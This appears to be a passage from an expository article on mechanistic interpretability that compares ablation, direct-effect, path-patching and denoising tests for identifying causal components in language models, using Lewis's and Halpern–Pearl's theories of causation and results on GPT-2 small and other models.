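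However, the first of these results follows partly from how the edges were labeled, because an edge whose removal had a large effect would not have counted as an OR edge. Chen and colleagues also found that edges whose contributions add had a significantly larger effect on the output than OR gates did. For this task at least, Mueller's guess about addition seems right for most of what drives the answer, though there are also some OR edges.

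In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for interchangeable groups of neurons in models answering two-step questions, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from a simpler question whose answer was the middle step. This usually made the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

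Addition can explain most of this apparent overdetermination. A model that adds the single-neuron effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. The answer flips once the accumulated effect exceeds the model's original preference for the right answer. When that preference is weak, two separate subsets can each flip it without any redundancy between them. Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases where the preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. The experiment also supplied new values instead of removing information, and it selected neurons for their measured or estimated individual effects, so it probably left out neurons whose effects were hidden by redundancy.

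Other researchers have found several largely separate circuits for one task in the same model, each able to perform the task alone. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports this for sets of attention heads, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports it for sets of edges. According to Yavuz, the second paper includes a very sparse circuit in which no single edge is indispensable. These results establish that a model has more than one way to do a task, but not that the intact model uses several of them at once, which overdetermination requires.

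### Components that pass the test

The rule may also let in too much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whole circuits, found by automated methods, for six tasks in five models. Removing any large set of components does some damage, so the comparison was with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

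If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers had clearly positive necessity for five of the six tasks. The exception was Boolean logic, even though its circuits contained much the same components from one example to the next.

The circuits did much worse on specificity, which compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the circuits of the other five tasks. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one discovery method and 5.4 with another. Evidently, the model needs most of the removed parts for almost any task. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task.

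Yavuz describes a group of neurons that passes the removal test without seeming to carry any relevant variable. On two-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions (resample ablation) also did almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model depends on this constant signal but can't be using it to identify Paris as the answer. With resample ablation, the rule would have correctly excluded these neurons.

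### Redundancy or the wrong features

When removing a variable has little effect, researchers often attribute this to redundancy. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave this explanation after an experiment on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9, at the last position in the sentence. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, the autoencoder had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the repeated name. Removing one of the ten most selective features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average for prompts where that feature's name was the answer, and had essentially no effect on other prompts.

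Munigety then removed several features at once. The last column below gives the fall expected from the single removals alone, if each name is the answer in one prompt out of 16 and removing any one feature causes a fall of 0.67 on its own prompts.

| Features removed | Mean logit difference | Observed fall | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | – | – |
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.54 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
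| 5 | 3.47 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

With fifteen features removed, the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time. Munigety concluded that the model has redundant pathways for the task. But redundancy isn't needed to explain the small fall from 3.71 to 3.47 after five removals, because each feature matters for only one name in 16 and averaging over all prompts dilutes its effect. The observed and expected falls stay close up to ten features. They diverge at fifteen, perhaps because the last five features were weaker, but Munigety measured individual effects only for the first ten.

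Redundancy is a plausible reason why removing a name's own feature causes a drop of only 0.67 out of about 3.7. One of the three name movers, head 10.0, writes to the same position a layer later and could supply the name again. But Munigety may also have picked the wrong features. The fifteen together explained only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole autoencoder. Among the ten most selective, the more selective features tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56, though from only ten points). The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34. For "Jane" the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16. When Munigety tried eight new names, other features were the most active, including one shared by four of the names. The autoencoder had apparently learned more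 general name features that Munigety did not select.

A better test would remove several features that respond to the same name, since there is no reason to expect features for different names to replace one another. If the features are redundant, removing them together should worsen predictions by more than the sum of their separate effects. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports some evidence of this kind from a language model with an unusual type of MLP layer. Removing single units changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of prediction error), but a larger ablation had more effect than its parts did when their separate effects were added together. The paper concludes that training had spread each feature over many units, and that researchers should remove the direction these units share.

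## The view that the effect should be measured with the rest of the network held fixed

Removing A from the backup network makes no difference, because B then supplies the missing output. One remedy is to stop B from responding by holding it at its original value of 0. The corresponding rule uses the direct effect in place of the total effect:

|DE| > τ

One worry is that this test puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether and under what conditions one may hold other things fixed when deciding what caused what, and several of their examples have the same structure as the example networks.

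### Causes that make no difference

Under the standard legal test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened but for the first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a second version of the story about the rock-throwers Suzy and Billy to show where this but-for test fails. In this version, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's throw was just as accurate and would have shattered it a moment later. Since the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, the but-for test implies that her throw was not a cause. Intuitively, her throw was a cause and Billy's was not.

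This is preemption. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same time, and there is no reason to call one throw the cause rather than the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis thought overdetermination was a poor test for a theory of causation because people have no clear judgements about it. Preemption is a better test, since most people agree about Suzy and Billy. The but-for test gives the same result in both cases, just as removing one component at a time gives the same results for the either-or network and the backup network.

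In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) accepted that c is a cause of e if e would not have happened without c, as the but-for test says, but he also allowed c to be a cause when e would have happened anyway, as long as a chain of events leads from c to e and each event depends on the one before. In the encyclopedia's example, an assassin shoots and kills a dictator, while a second assassin, who was ready to fire, sees the first pull the trigger and holds back. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired instead. Taking aim still counts as a cause on Lewis's account, because the bullet in mid-air depends on it and the death depends on the bullet, since by then the second assassin has already held back.

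The backup network contains a similar chain if B sits in a later layer than A. After B has read A and stayed at 0, A's contribution is still in the residual stream. Deleting it at that point would lower the output from 1 to 0, because B has already computed its value. The output therefore depends on the contribution, and the contribution depends on A. This deletion gives the same result as removing A with B held at 0, so in this network Lewis's theory supports measuring the direct effect.

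The theory also covers causes that make their effects less likely. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis imagines throwing a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. Throwing the switch lowers the chance of success but still causes the success, through the second system. By the same reasoning, the heads that Gupta and colleagues silenced in the smallest Pythia models may have produced the right name in the intact models, even though the models did slightly better without them.

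Chains of dependence don't show that Suzy's throw caused the shattering, however. Her rock's flight depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on that flight, because Billy's rock is also on its way. Lewis's theory also makes causation transitive, so that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample by Douglas Ehring, in which Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame, but it is odd to say that they caused the ignition.

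Mueller thinks that dependence will rarely carry over along a chain from one component, A, through another, B, to the network's output. It is guaranteed to carry over if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to the output runs through B. Individual neurons and heads are unlikely to meet these conditions, because many neurons influence B at once and many paths go around it. The whole residual stream is such a bottleneck, but it is too coarse to interpret. So if one head strongly affects a second, and the second strongly affects the output, this is weak evidence that the first affects the output.

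Lewis later tried comparing Suzy's throw with the same throw in a world without Billy. The process from throw to shattering is the same in both, and without Billy the shattering would depend on the throw. For a network, this would mean deleting the suspected backup before testing A. Lewis was dissatisfied with this idea too, partly because of a case in which a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. Either order would have been enough alone, but the soldiers obey the higher rank. Deleting one order at a time can't show this, but changing the major's order to "Retreat!" would. Similarly, a later head in a network could read two copies of a variable and follow the same one whenever they differ.

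### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) defines causation using models made of variables, equations that give each variable's value from the others, and a context that sets the outside conditions. A trained network is such a model, with its input as the context. As McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know the network's equations exactly, which is almost never true elsewhere in science.

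An effect may depend on its cause only under some contingency, and not in the actual circumstances. Suppose two fires are approaching a house and the first burns it down. If firefighters had arrived between the two fires, the house would have survived without the first one, so under that contingency its destruction depends on the first fire. But if the first fire had never started, the destruction would depend on the second. The definition has to exclude this second contingency, or the second fire will also count as a cause.

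Write [X ← x′]φ for "φ would hold if X were set to x′", where X may be one variable or several. In every version of the definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually hold.
- AC2: φ depends on X under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, lighting a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire. The versions differ only in AC2. The original version splits the variables into a set W, whose values the contingency may change, and a set Z, which contains X and everything else. It then requires values x′ and w such that

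(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ

(b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values

Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency. Part (b) requires φ to hold under the same contingency when X keeps its actual value, even after restoring any of the other variables in Z to their actual values. Part (b) rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would depend on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and when that fact is restored, the bottle stays whole even though he threw.

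An updated version extends (b) to every subset of W, because the original gave a strange result in some cases. In one example, a man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't fire, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The original definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had fired and the third had not.

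Halpern's modified definition is simpler. It allows the contingency only to freeze variables at the values they actually had:

(aᵐ) [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ, where w is the actual value of W

Part (b) is no longer needed, because setting variables to values they already have changes nothing. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with "Billy's rock hits" held at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

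The interpretability experiment has the same form as Halpern's model, in which Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit. When u = 1, component B of the backup network follows the same rule, B = 1 − A. The modified definition permits freezing B at 0 while removing A. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the attention layer that produces it in the intact network or the parts that compensate after that layer is removed, and they suggested using actual causality to approach the question. Under the modified definition, the responsible component in the backup network is A, which was active in the intact network.

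However, the definition requires only that some choice of W works. Freezing everything else gives the direct effect, and freezing nothing gives the total effect. A component can therefore be an actual cause without having a direct effect, if the effect appears when some of the other components are free to respond. Testing every choice is infeasible. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so for any one head there are 2¹⁴³, or about 10⁴³, sets of other heads to freeze. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so a fast method that works in all cases is unlikely to exist.

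### Measuring direct effects and patching paths

Experimenters can calculate component A's direct effect on a logit from A's output. To measure other direct effects, they save every component's output on the clean prompt and A's output on the corrupted prompt. They then rerun the clean prompt, replacing A's output with its corrupted output and holding every other component at its clean output.

McGrath and colleagues also define the complementary quantity, the indirect effect. Component Z keeps its original value z, and the other components M take the values m̃ that they have after the ablation:

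IE = Y(u | do(Z = z, M = m̃)) − Y(u)

In the backup network, A stays at 1 while B goes to 1, so the output rises from 1 to 2 and the indirect effect is +1. In the counterweight network, A stays at 1 while B goes to 0, and the indirect effect is +0.7. When contributions add, as they do for logits if the normalising factor is fixed, the total effect is the direct effect plus the indirect effect. The indirect effect then equals Rushing and Nanda's self-repair, and freezing the other components removes it from the measurement.

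Components that write at an earlier position in the text, such as the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, have no direct effect on the next token. Wang and colleagues' path patching can still reach them, because it can also measure an effect that runs through a chosen receiver. Let S be the sending head and R the receiving head:

1. Run the clean and the corrupted sentence and save the output of every head on both.
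2. Run the clean sentence with S at its corrupted output and all the other heads at their clean outputs, letting the MLP layers recompute. Record the input that reaches R.
3. Run the clean sentence once more, giving R the recorded input and leaving everything after R free to respond. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing prevents the heads between S and R from compensating in the second step, but heads can still compensate in the third. If R is a name mover, the backup name movers can respond to the change in its output and hide part of the effect, unless the experimenter freezes them too or measures the change at R itself.

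Patching one path at a time can also miss components that ordinary removal would find. Suppose A and B in the either-or network both copy their value from an earlier component E. Removing E lowers the output from 1 to 0. But changing only what A receives from E leaves B at 1, and changing only what B receives leaves A at 1, so the output stays at 1 in both cases. Halpern uses this structure to argue against an earlier proposal by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock to test causes along single paths. Patching both receivers together solves the problem here, provided the experimenter knows which receivers to patch together.

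### Verdicts on the four networks

The table gives direct effects for u = 1, with 0 as the replacement value. In the last two columns, the effect to be explained is that the output is at least as high as in the intact network.

| Network | Direct effect of removing A | Direct effect of removing B | Causes (modified) | Causes (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1 | −1 | A and B, each alone | A and B, each alone |
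| Either-or | 0 | 0 | A and B jointly | A and B, each alone |
| Backup | −1 | 0 | A | A |
| Counterweight | −1 | +0.7 | A | A |

The backup network is where freezing does best. A counts and B doesn't, which matches what the two components contribute before anyone intervenes.

Freezing B at its original value of 1 doesn't reveal A's effect in the either-or network, because B = 1 is already enough for the full output. The modified definition treats A = 1 and B = 1 together as one cause, since both must change before the output does. The original definition also allows B to be set to 0, which makes the output depend on A, so it counts each component as a separate cause. Halpern and Pearl argued that some genuine causes show up only under contingencies that did not occur. In a later paper, Halpern replied that the modified definition, unlike the original, can distinguish a case where either of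 two causes is enough from one where both are necessary. An experimenter who wants to find A's effect in such a network has to change B as well.

This failure matters more for components that feed a later neuron whose response levels off than for heads that write directly to the logits, where contributions add as in the sum network.

The definitions also require a yes-or-no effect, and what counts as a cause can depend on the cutoff chosen for that effect. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If 120 kg was enough to kill them, each company is a cause. If 80 kg was enough, the modified definition counts only the first company, and if 50 kg was enough, it counts the two jointly. In the sum network, A and B are separate causes of the output reaching 2 but only a joint cause of it reaching 1. Similarly, a head that adds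 0.5 to a lead of 3 logits would not alone be a cause of the model preferring the right name. The direct effect avoids this problem because it is a number, but applying the threshold τ reintroduces it.

Dyrkolbotn (2017) raises a further difficulty for the modified definition in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a full one, and he dies. Under this definition, if Julie could have given him nothing, her dose alone is the cause. If her only alternative was half a dose, the two doses are jointly the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's other options.

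The choice of ablation method creates the same dependence, because whether A counts as part of the cause can depend on the value the experimenter substitutes for B. Suppose that in the either-or network A is 0.5 and B is 1. Zero ablation of B lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, so B alone causes the output to reach 1. If mean ablation sets B to 0.5 instead, the output stays at 1 unless A also falls, so A becomes part of the cause.

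The result can also depend on how finely researchers divide the network. Halpern considers a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started by itself, and adds variables for whether it started from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both. If the first two are held at their actual value of 0, the fire would not have occurred without the lightning, so the lightning is now a cause in its own right. An either-or network could have three such neurons, whose sum is the output. Halpern regards the changed verdict as a strength, because someone who includes these variables is interested in how the fire came about. Although researchers don't choose which neurons a trained network contains, they still choose whether to intervene on single neurons or on whole layers.

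### Combinations that never occur

In the backup network, freezing B at 0 and removing A gives A = 0 and B = 0 while u = 1. The network would never reach this state on its own, because B rises whenever A is less than u. One might doubt that we can learn anything about the network's actual computation from how it behaves in such a state.

Halpern describes a story in which such a combination makes the definition give the wrong answer. Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make Bodyguard look good. Victim drinks the coffee and survives. If one holds the poison fixed, Victim would have died without the antidote, so all versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of survival. This seems wrong, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

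The story has the same equations as the backup network. Let A be 1 if the antidote is in the coffee, and let B be 1 if there is no poison. Then B = 1 − A, and Victim survives if A + B is at least 1. The same equations describe the rock-throwers when both throw, if A stands for Suzy's rock hitting and B for Billy's. Yet most people would call Suzy's throw a cause and hesitate to call the antidote one. If both judgements are right, the equations alone can't determine what causes what. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already reached that conclusion and added a theory of what normally happens. Under this theory, a contingency doesn't count if it is less normal than the actual situation, and poison without an antidote is abnormal given Assassin's plan.

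If applied strictly, the same restriction might disqualify A in the backup network, and even Suzy, because the modified definition relies on a case in which Billy's accurate throw misses an unbroken bottle. The original definition can instead use the more ordinary contingency that Billy doesn't throw. The corresponding experiment would give B an input of 0 while A still receives 1. B then computes 0 by its own rule whether or not A is present, so removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0. This supports counting A without setting B to a value that contradicts its equation.

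Ordinary ablation creates unnatural states too, because A is never 0 when u is 1. How much this matters depends on what processes the unnatural combination. For a direct effect on a logit, the frozen outputs are only summed, and no later head or neuron responds to them. Path patching is more vulnerable to this problem, because the receiving head computes its output from an input that may never have occurred in training.

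### Effects inside the network

A direct effect on the output can't show how a network builds an intermediate variable, such as the signal from the duplicate-token heads. The definition of actual causation doesn't exclude those heads, because the experimenter can hold the backups fixed and let the heads along the relevant path vary. The effect φ can also be the value of an internal variable. Mueller's experiment on numbered lists in Pythia-70M similarly measured effects on a feature's activation.

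Mueller recommends keeping at least some of these local effects, but including all of them would make the graph too large to understand. The Pythia search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations. These features may reflect the many citations in the search texts more than the way the model continues a list. Mueller again proposes using more varied texts and checking the results on separate data to exclude components relevant to only a few inputs.

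### Contributions that later layers undo

In the counterweight network, A has a direct effect of −1, although the intact output is only 0.3. If B always cancels 70% of A's contribution, the full 1 never reaches the output, and a researcher who reported only A's direct effect would overstate its influence. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for the common practice of interpreting a layer by what it writes to the logits. They say that where later MLP layers reliably undo part of that contribution, researchers should also account for the effect of those layers.

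A defender can reply that direct effects are terms in a sum. A contributes 1 and B contributes −0.7, which gives the correct output of 0.3, and the mistake would be to quote one term alone. This reply is fair when the amount B cancels varies between inputs, because the separate terms then show what each component does. It is less convincing when B always cancels A completely, as can happen when one layer reverses the layer before it.

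McGrath and colleagues describe a toy network of this kind, in which B = −A and the output is always 0. Removing A with B frozen lowers the output to −1, so A has a large direct effect, but a total effect of 0, in a network whose output never depends on the input. Component A in the backup network also has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0, but there the output is 1 and changes with the input. Someone who measured both effects could not distinguish the two networks without also changing the input and checking whether the output changes.

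## The view that a variable counts if supplying it is enough

Instead of removing a component from an intact run, one can start from a run in which the information is missing everywhere and put one component's value back. Under the sufficiency rule, a component counts if this is enough to bring back the output. Let u be the clean input, u′ the corrupted input, and z the value that component Z takes on u. The share of the output that comes back is

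recovery = [Y(u′ | do(Z = z)) − Y(u′)] / [Y(u) − Y(u′)]

Everything after Z recomputes, as in an ordinary ablation. Full restoration gives a recovery of 1, and a component counts if its recovery is above a threshold τ.

This test distinguishes the two networks that have the same direct and total effects. In the network where B = −A, copying A = 1 into a run with u = 0 makes B equal −1, so the output stays at 0. In the backup network, the same step raises the output from 0 to 1.

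Heimersheim and Nanda call this experiment denoising. In the reverse experiment, noising, the experimenter copies a corrupted value into the clean run, which amounts to resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement. In a third experiment, injection, the experimenter picks a value freely and sets or adds it in a run where the variable is absent, as when steering a model by adding a direction to its activations.

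### AND and OR circuits

Noising and denoising can give opposite results on the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three components, of which only C connects to the output. If C needs both A and B (an AND circuit), the experiments go as follows:

- Noising A leaves C with only one correct input, so the output breaks. Noising B or C also breaks it.
- Denoising A leaves B corrupted, so C stays off. Denoising B fails for the same reason, and only C's own clean value restores the output.

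If C needs just one of them (an OR circuit), the pattern reverses:

- Noising A leaves B correct, so C still works. Only noising C breaks the output.
- Denoising A turns C on, and so does denoising B or C itself.

A slightly more realistic example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing.

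Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value was computed from a clean head and a clean "Peace". In general, the clean value of a component in a late layer already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, whereas noising finds the parts along its whole length.

Whether a component is sufficient also depends on what the corrupted prompt leaves unchanged. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and changes only "Nobel", restoring the head does bring back "Prize". "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" are both completed by a country. A component that restores "Germany" is sufficient only in combination with whatever makes the model answer with a country. That mechanism works in both runs, so patching between them can't detect it.

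### Verdicts on the four networks

In the table, u = 1 is the clean input and u = 0 is the corrupted input, for which all four outputs are 0.

| Network | Clean output | Output with A restored | Output with B restored | Counts at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| Either-or | 1 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Counterweight | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | A |

Denoising works best on the either-or network, where neither removal nor freezing identifies either component. Corrupting the input has already set both components to 0, so restoring either one shows its full effect. This answers Mueller's objection to single removals, at least for overdetermination. In the sum network, restoring either component recovers half the output, so neither would count if full restoration were required.

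In the counterweight network, restoring A brings back the whole 0.3, because B responds to it as in the clean run. Restoring B alone pushes the output below zero, because B has nothing to offset.

In the backup network, A counts, as it should if one cares about what produced the output, but the backup, B, does not. B's clean value is 0, the same as its corrupted value, so copying it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, in which either component is enough. That description fits removal experiments but not denoising, where a fully dormant backup restores nothing. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant, so denoising could find what they contribute in the intact model, but not the extra amount they supply when the name movers are removed.

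Injection would find B, because setting B to 1 while u = 0 gives an output of 1. However, B takes the value 1 only after A is removed, so this shows what B could do, not what it does in the intact network.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues turned these toy circuits into a method for real models. They describe a circuit as a set of gates, each with one receiving component and the components that send to it. In an AND gate the receiver needs all its senders, in an OR gate it needs any one, and in an ADDER gate the contributions add up. Their toy model has two attention heads with constant outputs whose sum is x, and the receiver computes one of these functions:

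- AND: max(0, x − 1)
- OR: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)
- ADDER: max(0, x)

The OR function equals min(1, x) and is therefore the either-or network.

They prove case by case that noising recovers every edge of AND gates but not of OR gates, that denoising recovers every edge of OR gates but not of AND gates, and that both recover every edge of ADDER gates. The AND and OR cases follow Heimersheim and Nanda's reasoning. For an ADDER gate with senders A₁ and A₂, noising A₁ lowers the sum from A₁ + A₂ to A₂, and denoising A₁ raises it from 0 to A₁, so both interventions reveal the effect. When a search such as ACDC uses denoising, it has the same weakness with AND gates that it normally has with OR gates. It discards the first sender it tests, leaves that sender's clean value in place, and then finds the second.

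These results suggest running both searches and comparing them. Chen and colleagues label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The labels are reliable only if the two searches are about equally strict. Chen and colleagues compared a 100-edge noising circuit for the indirect-object task with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. The method mislabelled many ADDER edges as AND when the denoising circuit was much smaller than the noising circuit, and as OR when it was much larger. They therefore kept the two circuits about the same size.

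In GPT-2 small, AND gates usually joined components with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates joined interchangeable components, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The three name movers appeared in an ADDER gate at the output, as expected of heads that write directly to the logits.

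How common OR gates appear to be depends on the search method. With ACDC, the numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges were nearly equal. A gradient-based method and a method that learns which edges to keep both found far fewer OR edges, because they favour edges with large individual effects. The match between AND and OR edges under ACDC may partly result from circuit size. If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. The experiments show that some connections in GPT-2 small behave like OR gates, but they give no reliable estimate of how many.

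Chen and colleagues also tested the combined circuits on two other tasks, completing a range of years and making a pronoun agree with its subject. On all three tasks, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The combined circuits were more consistent between runs. For the indirect-object task, pairs of 1,000-edge ACDC circuits found by noising differed in about 22 more edges than pairs of combined circuits did. But a combined circuit reproduced the model's behaviour no better than a noising circuit, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit is mostly theoretical.

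In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since used the gates to study how tasks conflict when a model is fine-tuned. Two tasks that rely on the same component need not conflict if one of them has a substitute for it, so the researchers translated each circuit into logical clauses and counted the clauses that could not all be true together.

### Missing partners and trivial successes

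The sufficiency rule leaves out components that matter only in combination. If two components feed an AND gate, neither counts, because supplying one alone is not enough, even though the network uses both. When the two carry different information, as with "Nobel" and "Peace", a narrower corrupted prompt can help by corrupting only one of them. When both carry the same variable, no prompt can corrupt only one, so the experimenter has to add a noising test or restore both together.

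The rule can also be too easy to satisfy. In any transformer, on any task, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer reproduces the clean output exactly, because the logits depend on nothing else. This shows that the information is present by that point, but not which component computed it or what form it takes.

Researchers can make the test more demanding by looking for the earliest layer at which restoration works, or by restoring only a small part of the stream. Restoring the behaviour with a single direction out of hundreds seems much more informative than restoring it with all of them. But a search over directions may find one that works for reasons unrelated to how the model normally behaves.

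### Values the network never takes

Injection can easily push a component beyond its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. A component that normally adds 0.1 to a logit would then add 1.5, which could change an answer that its normal value would not affect.

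Denoising avoids this problem by copying a value that the component took on a real input, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which a network's normal activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r). Each coordinate is within its usual range, but the point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The either-or network is another example, since restoring A gives A = 1 and B = 0, which the network never produces by itself.

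They also found such shifts when they applied three common methods to trained models. They call a shift harmless if later layers ignore it. For example, a later layer may respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, not to its size. A shift is pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. Whether a shift does harm depends on the claim, because showing that an intervention controls the output requires less than showing that the model normally uses the same pathway.

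### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already given a worked example of the pernicious kind. Their subject was patching along a single direction in activation space. If v is a direction of length 1, h the activations in the run being changed, and h′ the activations in the run being copied from, the patched activations are

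h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction that changes the output in the intended way.

Their toy network takes an input x and computes three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output, since the first has a weight of zero and the second never varies. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 adds 2 to each of the first two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although h₃ is still 1. The patch takes its information about the input from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, and changes the output through h₂, which is normally 0.

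Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about whether to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence. The researchers searched for a direction that carries this position, both among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each patch after deleting the part of the direction that should have no influence. For the MLP, this is the part that its output weights map to zero, and for the residual stream, it is the part that the name movers do not read. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that on average the model gave the wrong name the higher score, which was the aim of the patch.

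| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the direction in the MLP nearly halved the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly raised it. Removing the part of the direction that the output weights ignore also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. It was also close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. So a late residual stream, where patching everything is trivially sufficient,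 may be one of the safer places to look for a single direction, because no earlier component at that position can bypass the patch.

Makelov and colleagues gave further evidence that such directions are easy to find. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they found directions that changed answers about facts in the same misleading way. They argue that this explains why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

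Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They develop and use DAS, and they consider these directions discoveries about how the network represents information. One of their arguments applies the deletion test to h₃, the unit that carries the input in the toy network. Part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Patching along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the full change, so by this test the true direction would also be an illusion.

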